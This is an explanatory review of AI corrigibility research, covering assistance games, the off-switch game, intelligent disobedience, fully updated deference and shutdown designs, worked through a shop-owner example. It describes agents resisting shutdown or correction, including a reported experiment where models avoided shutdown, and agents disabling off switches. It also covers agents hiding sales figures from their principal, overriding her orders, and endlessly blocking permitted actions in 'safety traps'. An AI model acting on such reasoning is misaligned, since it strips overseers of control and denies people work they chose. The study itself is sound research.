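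They also found that the theoretically best robot isn't the safest one when its model may be wrong. A simpler robot ignores its starting beliefs and acts on the weights θ that make the human's orders so far most probable. It obeys a first order if at least one θ would make that order best, given a technical limit on the size of the weights. Misjudging how noisy her orders are doesn't change its actions, because the error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The theoretically best robot balances her orders against its starting beliefs, so the same error can change what it does.

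### A trial period of obedience

The simpler robot's habit of obeying first orders can serve as a test for missing features. For an initial period, the robot carries out every order. For each one separately, it also finds the θ that best explains the order and checks whether the order would be the best option under that θ. If the robot's list of features is complete, nearly every order should pass this check. If too many fail, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

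The test gives the right result for the owner with the regulars. If the agent tracks only profit and she orders 10% off in four of the first ten weeks, it cannot explain four of her ten orders. It therefore concludes that its model is incomplete and leaves the prices to her.

If she orders 20% off every time, the test detects nothing, because a negative weight on profit explains all ten orders perfectly. The designer can fix this by giving the agent the assumption that nobody dislikes money. Armstrong and Mindermann say any such inference needs a normative assumption of this kind. All ten orders then count as unexplained, and the agent keeps obeying.

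A slightly better model can be more dangerous. Suppose the agent tracks takings as well as profit. It explains her orders by supposing that she likes high takings, passes its own test, and begins to act on its estimates. Then a wholesaler offers to buy 250 items a week at $8. If the agent accepts and puts the shop's price back to $10, takings rise from $6,000 to $7,000 a week and profit from $1,500 to $2,500. But the regulars stop coming, which the agent doesn't measure.

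*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit in a robot arm. In one scenario, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. The method has the robot estimate both her goal and how well each goal it can represent explains the push. If none explains it well, the robot has grounds to suspect its own model. But sometimes a goal the robot can represent explains the push fairly well even though the person wants something outside its model. The robot then mistakes the missing feature for slight noise in her behaviour. Bobu and colleagues think that only much more input from the person can solve this, since each push may fit some goal even when no single goal fits them all.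 In the shop, the agent would therefore need to watch what the owner does when increasing takings conflicts with keeping regulars, ideally before the wholesaler calls.

An order that makes no sense to the agent may therefore mean that the owner is erratic, in which case the agent has more to gain by disobeying, or that the agent's model is missing something, in which case it should disobey less. The trial period settles the question in the owner's favour. Some researchers go further and argue that an agent should accept correction whatever its model implies.

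Even when the robot has a complete list of features, the human may still be unable to show it what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small stack. They can build one of two shapes. The first still needs two blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second. If she puts a block on top, the robot finishes the second shape. If she puts one at the side, that is some evidence for the first shape, but it is also a good move towards the second. The robot still thinks the second is more likely and finishes that one, so she has no move that can stop it.

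The robot can fix this by treating her move as a deliberate signal. If she wanted the second shape and knew the robot was watching, she would put her block on top, where its meaning is clear. So if she puts it at the side, she must want the first shape, and the robot builds that one however sure it was at the start. This relies on the person choosing her moves with the robot in mind. Other researchers have worried that such robots are more sensitive to errors in their model of the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this approach makes a robot respond more to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate.

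Spizzirri's more basic objection is that assistance games assume the human has a utility function. He grants that making the robot uncertain about which function she has is better than ignoring the uncertainty. But if her values have no common measure, a longer list of features won't help, because no true θ exists for the robot to find.

### Solving the game at scale

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because planning while unsure of someone's goal takes an enormous amount of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor, but studies still used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

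The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human builds a house in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, and an assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

A standard learning method failed at this because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded this way might gain by stopping the human from working so that it could do the work itself. Their solution was to separate prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next,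 and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and choose a good one.

The first tests paired the assistant with a simulated human on houses it had never seen. Alone, the simulated human took 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated human took 158 actions and the pair finished 80%. A more realistic simulated human took 179 actions with the assistant and 245 alone.

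Then 16 people each built a house several times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Their average helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale were 3.1 for the new assistant, 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed that when the new assistant had built something wrong and the player corrected it by breaking one or two of the blocks, it removed the others itself.

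The experiment also provides evidence against modelling people as noisily rational. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated humans. The worst assistants had trained with the two simulated humans that chose actions by maximising reward, one of which was roughly noisily rational. These two simulated humans finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The best assistants had trained with simulated humans that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. An agent that has to tell a mistake from a preference probably needs a similarly realistic model of how people make mistakes.

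So assistance games are no longer used only to prove theorems, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted them to agents that converse in ordinary language. But the Minecraft players knew exactly what they wanted, because the game showed them the finished house as a transparent blueprint. Only the assistant had to guess. No player wanted a house that would have disappointed them, and a wrong block took one action to remove. The study is good evidence that an agent can infer a clear goal and speed up the work, but almost no evidence that an agent can tell when someone's orders are defeating her own goal, as in the shop owner's case.

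Some researchers doubt that agents should aim to infer goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained on an inferred reward often finish tasks themselves when they should leave important decisions to the human. They instead trained a coding assistant to maximise the user's *empowerment*, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. An agent like this might keep the owner's prices easy to change without forming a view on what they should be. It would come closer to treating her wish as authority, but it would do nothing about the $500 unless it also told her.

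### Disobeying only to prevent harm

A guide dog has less freedom to disobey. It goes where its handler directs but refuses to step into traffic. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model this with a leader, who proposes each action, and a follower, who obeys or blocks it. When the follower blocks an action, nothing happens and the leader proposes again. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which actions are harmful.

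The leader and the follower have separate payoffs, unlike the players of an assistance game. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point each time it blocks a harmful action, loses one each time it blocks a harmless one, and gets nothing for reaching the goal.

In a game with a single step, the follower does best by blocking harmful actions and obeying the rest, so the leader can safely rely on it. Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call "safety traps", sets of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The leader keeps proposing actions, some of them harmful, and the follower keeps earning points by blocking the harmful ones. This prevents harm but never reaches the goal. The follower prefers it because reaching the goal would end the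 game, and with it the chance to earn more points.

Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid the trap if the goal is within reach. She proposes only actions that lead to the goal, and since the follower loses a point each time it blocks one, the follower eventually does better by giving in. This works only if she can recognise the way to the goal. Hornig and Mirsky also assume a follower that never makes mistakes and an unchanging environment, and they note that neither assumption holds for real systems.

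An agent whose developer scored it on losses prevented could trap the shop owner in a similar way. It might block the discount, the late opening hours and the new product line, each time with figures showing that she would probably have lost money. It would score very well while preventing her from ever trying anything in her shop.

The game also assumes that the follower knows which actions are harmful. A guide dog at a busy crossing more or less does, but the owner's agent doesn't, which is the hardest part of her case.

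## Why would an agent that is unsure of the goal let itself be overruled?

An agent that can't tell whether ending the discount would help or harm the shop owner has a reason to let her decide, because it can learn from her decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. The model describes when a robot would leave its own off switch alone, but it applies to any decision that a person can veto.

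A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee can't do that once it is off. Earlier researchers tried to adjust the objective so that the robot would accept shutdown, but at best they made it indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a robot that would prefer to keep the switch working.

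### The off-switch game

The game has one round. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It goes ahead without giving her a chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
- **Stop.** It does nothing, which is worth 0.
- **Propose.** It tells her what it would like to do and waits. The result is worth U if she allows the action and 0 if she vetoes it.

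This is an assistance game, so these are the robot's payoffs too.

If she judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative. Proposing is then worth the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true of the expected values:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of proposing, and the right side is the expected value of the better of acting and stopping. Proposing is therefore never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, because whichever option the robot chose on its own would then sometimes be wrong.

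Suppose the shop's agent is considering ending the discount. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner cares only about profit, in which case she would gain $500 a week. It estimates a 20% chance that her regulars' company is worth $2,000 a week to her, in which case she would lose the equivalent of $1,500 a week.

| | Only profit matters (0.8) | Regulars matter (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
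| End the discount | +$500 | −$1,500 | $100 |
| Leave it running | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Propose ending it and let her decide | +$500 | $0 | $400 |

Letting her decide is worth $300 a week more than acting alone, because her veto prevents an expected loss of that amount (0.2 × $1,500). If the agent were 99% sure that she cared only about profit, letting her decide would still be better, but only by $15 a week.

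The argument depends on her veto being evidence of what is good for her. She gets the final say because she is likely to use it well. If lightning sometimes switched the robot off, the robot would learn nothing about U from that and would have no reason to stay exposed to it.

### When she makes mistakes

Suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability e in either case, vetoing a change that would help her or allowing one that would harm her. Letting her decide is then worth

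0.8 × (1 − e) × $500 − 0.2 × e × $1,500 = $400 − $700e

Acting alone is still worth $100, so it is the better choice once e exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The agent should therefore let her decide even if she is wrong four times out of ten.

She has much less room for error if the agent is surer of her goal. If it is 95% sure that she cares only about profit, acting alone is better than deferring once her error rate e exceeds about 0.14, and at 99% the limit is about 0.03. Deferring therefore makes sense only if the agent has real uncertainty and the human has good enough judgement, and less of one requires more of the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing an action is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty only if the human makes no mistakes. They don't think deferring is always right, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool,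 which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A single error rate probably underrates the owner, because a noisily rational person makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With β at $500 as before, she would veto the $500 gain 27% of the time but allow the $1,500 loss only 5% of the time. Letting her decide is then worth about $278 a week. The agent would do better acting alone only if β were above about $3,200, when she would be close to guessing.

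If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of proposing over the robot's best choice alone is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her reversals aren't random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if her reversals were random.

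Suppose the owner vetoes every proposal. Her decisions don't vary with U, so the first term is zero and her veto has no value as evidence. In the shop, letting her decide is worth $0 and acting alone is worth $100, so the agent ends the discount without her. The agent overrides her because she is consistent, which is the wrong result if her wish has authority. Refusing every price change may be a poor policy, but it is a clear decision about her own shop.

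A designer can't make an agent both correctable and useful just by making it as unsure of the goal as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer, and found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many possible actions. They also conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

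### Other assumptions behind the result

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it had another way to learn about U, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. The shop's agent, for example, might search the owner's messages for signs that she likes her regulars. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts having no other way to learn about U as a third condition for deference, alongside the agent's uncertainty and the human's judgement.

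The game also ends after one decision, so a veto and a shutdown have the same effect. In a real shop, an agent can go back to work the day after its proposal fails, but not after she has switched it off. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) list three assumptions that the result is sensitive to: the game has a single round, the human is rational, and her feedback is free.

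Suppose the owner would respond to a bad proposal by switching the agent off for good, without considering what its later work is worth to her. If the agent values that work at F dollars a week, acting alone is worth 100 + F and proposing is worth 0.8 × (500 + F). Acting alone is worth more once F exceeds $1,500. An agent therefore has more reason to avoid giving her that choice when it expects to be more useful.

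*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether agents will want to learn from people at all. The result about proposing closely resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Under Good's assumptions, someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. An agent may also refuse it if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating by Bayes' rule can take more computation than any real machine has.

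Even an agent that wants to learn may misunderstand the answer. In an example that Neth takes from Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking is then only 0.5 better, so if a bad phone line makes Rob mistake her yes for a no, or her no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without asking.

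### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An agent that knew the owner's values perfectly might still need to ask her, because she may know something it doesn't, such as that the council is about to close the street. The agent also knows things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) added these differences in knowledge to the model and found that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking.

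In their main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that was written for one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code scores 0, and running it scores as follows:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
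|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose first that the agent always asks, and can't tell her what kind of code it has. She should refuse with version 1.0, since running the code would score −1 on average, and agree with version 2.0. The average score over the four combinations is 1.

They do better if the agent runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. She still refuses if she has version 1.0, which prevents the crash, and the average score rises to 7/4. No other strategy does as well. She can now infer from the agent's question that the code is for version 2.0.

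They do better still if the agent can tell her which code it has. She then runs only matching code, and the average score is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer to her without loss. This applies to the shop, where the owner knows what her regulars are worth to her and the agent knows the sales figures. Once the agent has sent her the figures and she has understood them, she is better placed to decide than it is.

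Garber and colleagues show with a second example that telling people more doesn't always make an agent defer more. In this example, the person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and again the agent can't tell her the type.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

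If she can see only the first digit of her version number, the agent should always ask. She agrees if she sees a 2 and refuses if she sees a 1, for an average score of 1. If she can see the whole number, the agent should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She then refuses only if she has version 1.0, the one case that would lose 5 points, and the average rises to 4/3. If the agent still asked about both types, she couldn't tell them apart, and the average would be only 7/6. Her extra knowledge lets them divide the work better, with the agent consulting her less.

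Letting the agent say a little more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message turns an agent that always defers into one that hardly ever does. If the person doesn't consider what the agent's question implies, giving her more information can even lower the score. The agent could then gain by keeping her less informed, for example by hiding a shop's sales figures from its owner.

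Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. In their model, the agent that bypasses the person also gets her the best available score. They argue that this may still harm her because the scores may leave out something she cares about, as the shop agent's numbers leave out the regulars.

### When she can't compare the options

In the original game, the robot starts with beliefs about U that have no stated source. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a step in which the robot forms these beliefs. The human first sends the robot a record of choices she has made between pairs of options. The robot learns her values from these choices, suggests a new option, and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. In an earlier version of the game, Wängberg,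 Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, modelled an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues find this unrealistic and assume instead that the human confuses options of similar value.

The original results largely survive:

| | The robot is certain of her values | The robot is unsure of her values |
|---|---|---|
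| She makes no errors | Deferring ties with the robot's best choice | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

The left-hand column matters because many machine-learning models produce a single best estimate without measuring its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot of this kind learned a person's values from 30 error-prone choices and never deferred. Robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and rough estimates of uncertainty led to much the same decisions as more careful ones. This partly answers Neth's point about computation, since an agent may not need exact updating to have a reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues accept that whether an agent will keep updating its beliefs properly is still an open problem.

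They also consider a person who has no single ranking to learn. Suppose the owner cares about profit and about her regulars, but has no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. If the agent keeps making her choose, she may put more weight on profit one week and on her regulars the next. Neither answer is a mistake, but an agent that assumes she has one consistent ranking will treat her answers as errors, which puts her in the bottom row of the table. If the agent is also certain of its estimate, it never defers to her. Developers commonly create this problem when they train chatbots on forced choices between two replies.

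Benavoli and colleagues propose letting a person say that she can't compare two options. The agent then keeps a separate score for each thing she values, and ranks one option above another only if it wins on every score. Under this rule, no alternative ranks above deferring to a person who makes no errors. The rule also partly answers Spizzirri's objection that assistance games force all of a person's values onto one scale.

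However, the scores alone don't guarantee that the agent will defer. Ending the discount would give the owner more profit but fewer regulars, so the scores rank it neither above nor below deferring. Benavoli and colleagues protect her by adding a rule that the agent takes no action when the options are incomparable. They also concede that their guarantees fail in cases like those of Garber and colleagues, where the human and the agent have different beliefs about the world.

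*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that faces a series of decisions rather than just one, and at each decision it either acts or asks for oversight. It learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act when acting is safe. Its willingness to defer therefore depends on whether its designers chose the right rewards, not on its uncertainty about the principal's values.

### Getting through to a confident agent

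A veto helps the owner only if the agent gives her the chance to use it. Otherwise she has to change its decision through her own actions, and in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, no action available to the person could do this.

Their analysis shows how little a person can achieve against a confident robot. Let b be the probability that the robot gives to her real goal before she moves. If the robot assumes that she acts as she would alone, then even her most helpful move can raise this probability only to

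2b / (1 + b)

A robot that starts at 20% can therefore reach at most 33%, however rational it believes her to be. It needs to start above one third to end above one half. If the robot instead reads her move as a deliberate signal, this limit no longer applies, and one move can take it from 20% to near certainty.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works perfectly if each goal has a move that signals only that goal, and if signalling doesn't slow the person's progress. The robot can then find the best strategy with about as little computation as if it had known her goal from the start. The proof assumes that she chooses without error, and the method doesn't yet handle moves that fit several goals.

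The order "keep the discount" could come from an owner who is wrong about profit or from one who wants to keep her regulars. If she takes a few more seconds to type "keep the discount, I know it loses $500 a week", only the second explanation fits. An agent that understands why she added those words can go from being fairly sure she is mistaken to being almost sure she isn't.

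## Should an agent accept correction even when it is sure it knows better?

An agent that is unsure what the shop owner wants has a reason to let her decide. That reason weakens as the agent grows more confident and disappears once it is certain. But the agent can be certain and still be wrong, which is when the owner most needs a working veto.

### What corrigibility requires

"Corrigible" is an old word for correctable. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements for a corrigible agent:

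- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as an off switch if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other agents.

They wanted all this to hold even when the agent's goal is wrong, because programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt. By default an agent protects whatever goal it has, since it would achieve less of that goal after being switched to another. If a developer mistakenly gives the shop's agent the goal of maximising takings, the agent may understand that the owner meant profit. But switching to profit would lower takings, so the agent would count the correction as a loss.

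The developer could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues think this is generally the wrong approach, because the agent would still have its old incentives and would look for behavior the penalties don't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Making the agent unsure of its goal is also not enough, because the rule by which it learns the goal may be wrong. In their deliberately simple example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a shop agent that learns the owner's goals only from her accounts might be very unsure what those goals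 are, yet be unable to learn from her telling it that the accounts leave out what she cares about.

The four requirements don't include carrying out every order. The owner's agent could refuse to print a misleading price label, tell her why, and still hand back the till when she asks for it. The case for stopping when asked is stronger than the case for obeying other orders, because stopping usually leaves her no worse off than having no agent, while other orders can put the agent's abilities to any use, including harming her staff or customers. The agent also doesn't need to understand her reasons to stop.

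An agent that accepts correction can still warn its principal before complying. In a scenario from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a principal orders an agent to shut itself off. The agent considers giving a warning but is highly confident that the principal already understands.

Stopping immediately can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent running heavy machinery on a building site should drop the controls as soon as it is told to stop, since this could endanger people nearby. Similarly, a shop agent in charge of the freezers should presumably leave them running when it stops.

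### A plus sign in place of a minus

Small programming errors can undo the deference that assistance games seem to guarantee. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which a person tells a robot which of two actions to take. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the technical name for an assistance game.) The safe action is worth 1 to her, and the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only she knows which.

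In nine games out of ten, the robot has the right reward function. In the tenth, a sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. It then believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action regardless of what she orders or how much it learns from her.

The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of games. Those games contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to her average score. She scores at most 2 in each of the other games, so her average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, which is worse than she would do with no robot.

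If the robot decides whether to comply, it makes no difference that she can order a shutdown after it has chosen the risky action. The robot treats her order as information about which case it is in, and it would continue with the risky action in either case. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, she can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. She scores 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

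Milli and colleagues' guarantee for the best robot doesn't cover this game, because it assumes a correct model. Their trial period of obedience can also fail. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. In the shop, this might be an agent whose software records both 10% off and 20% off as "discount". The owner orders 10% off for ten weeks, and the agent passes the test by predicting "discount" correctly every time. It then takes over and sets 20% off, which lowers her profit by $300 a week. When she complains that she wanted her discount, the agent concludes that she already has it, because its software uses the same label for both.

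Carey concludes that an off switch should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors, since people need it most when everything else has failed. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly. The main system must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, but in several of his other examples a faulty robot has such a reason. He thinks a suitable design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

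### An agent with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, is known for a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers in order to learn from people will stop deferring once it has learned all it can.

In the off-switch example, the agent is 80% sure that the owner cares only about profit. If she is wrong one time in ten, letting her decide is worth $330 a week, compared with $100 for acting alone, so her veto is worth $230 a week to the agent. Now suppose the agent can find out for certain what she cares about. It would then end the discount only when that helps her, which is worth $400 a week on average, and her veto would cost $70 a week. An agent that expects to become certain also has a reason to object if she tries to switch it off before then.

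However, this seems harmless if the agent has learned the truth, because it then knows that she wants the $500 and that her veto is a mistake. If it has learned something false, the model it started with was wrong, and errors in that model would cause problems for almost any design. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is a problem of model misspecification.

Stuart Russell made a similar reply to Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. He added that if the agent's goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value available, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

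But the main reason for wanting corrigibility was protection in case the learning went wrong. A defence that treats misspecification as a separate problem leaves out the case corrigibility was meant for. Yudkowsky also answered that an agent stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from human values. He said that even with a nearly perfect rule, an agent missing one line of code would not let anyone add it.

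Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether an agent can end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that it can, because a person's behaviour fits many different goals however long the agent watches. Russell's figure of 99.9% doesn't settle the question, because leaving out one feature can be a large error. For instance, leaving out the regulars can make a loss of $1,500 a week look like a gain of $500.

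Suppose two shop owners both order the agent to keep a discount. The first cares only about profit but has got used to a full shop. The second keeps the discount because she enjoys her regulars' company, which the agent's model of her leaves out. When she tells it, "I like having them here," the agent dismisses this as a rationalization, because it has learned that people invent pleasant reasons for their habits. It is equally sure about both owners and ends both discounts. It is right about the first owner but wrong about the second, and only a veto that works without the agent's agreement can protect her.

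Such a veto costs the first owner $500 a week until the agent persuades her. She doesn't have to lose the agent's help for good, though, because she can switch it off, have its model corrected and restart it. The developer could also have the agent show each owner what it has learned before it acts. The second owner would then probably notice that her regulars weren't on the list.

### Would an agent that cares about her preferences resist?

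In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that resistance is as likely as these arguments imply. He challenges the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people couldn't shut it down. One argument for this claim is the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, apart from the consequences.

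Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but when asked to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. An AI agent might likewise stop when asked, either because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous or because the agent cares about respecting what people ask of it.

The first reason, the off-switch argument, has little force for an agent that is already certain. The second still applies, because an agent that cares about respecting her request can stop even while it is sure she is wrong. This is close to treating her wish as authority. Developers would have to instil respect for her requests correctly, and a sign error could reverse it, as with any other value. But they could probably check that one value more easily than a complete account of what she wants from her shop.

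Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told to put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three models stopped avoiding shutdown when they were told how to shut themselves down.

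Thorstad takes this as weak evidence for catastrophic risk, since nothing harmful was at stake and most of the trouble came from one model. All three models date from 2025, so the experiment is also a poor guide to current ones. Still, it suggests that the owner should make a stop order unmistakable, because some of the models may not have understood that they were supposed to stop.

### Attempts to build it in

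Soares and colleagues also formalized their requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not prevent or cause the press, and must build only agents that also obey the button. Otherwise it should do its task.

They tried to meet these requirements through the agent's rewards. If shutting down brings too little reward, the agent has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If it brings too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving. They therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then shuts down when told and won't give up any reward to change the chance of a shutdown.

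But the agent won't give up any reward to keep the shutdown button working either, and it plans as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose an agent earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent instead arranges to be shut down whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent counts only the outcomes in which the button isn't pressed, so it values this plan at 10. The plan doesn't make heads any more likely, and it may lead the agent to shut down whenever it has bad luck.

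Newer proposals do better in theory. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that applies to any goal, including a wrong one, and meets all the formal requirements except the one about building other agents, which needs an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps a small set of safety values separate from the task reward and ranks them above it. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's idea that training could make corrigibility a stable disposition by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since even nearly corrigible behaviour may prevent the worst outcomes.

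### What it means for the owner to be in control

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines these ideas in terms of an agent's behaviour, whatever its motives. Under its definitions, shutting down an agent includes shutting down any other agents it has set to work.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to, even in situations where she normally wouldn't. |
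| Vigilance | She asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to do worse by letting the agent continue. |
| Caution | Shutting the agent down leaves her, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline. |
| Shutdown instructability | The agent is obedient and cautious, and it ensures that she is vigilant. |
| Shutdown alignment | The agent shuts down whenever she can expect to do worse if it continues, whether or not she asks. |
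| Non-obstruction | If her values and orders changed, she would still do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down. |

Caution is on the list because an agent could obey every shutdown order and still make itself so indispensable that the owner never dares to give one. Vigilance matters in the shop because an owner who skims her messages isn't vigilant. An agent that ensures her vigilance has to make sure she takes in the sales figures, and a design that only removes the agent's interest in influencing her gives it no reason to do that.

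Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent leaves a person no worse off, on average, than the baseline. A cautious, shutdown-aligned agent does too, and it needs less supervision because it acts on the person's values without waiting for orders. The two agents differ when the person changes her mind.

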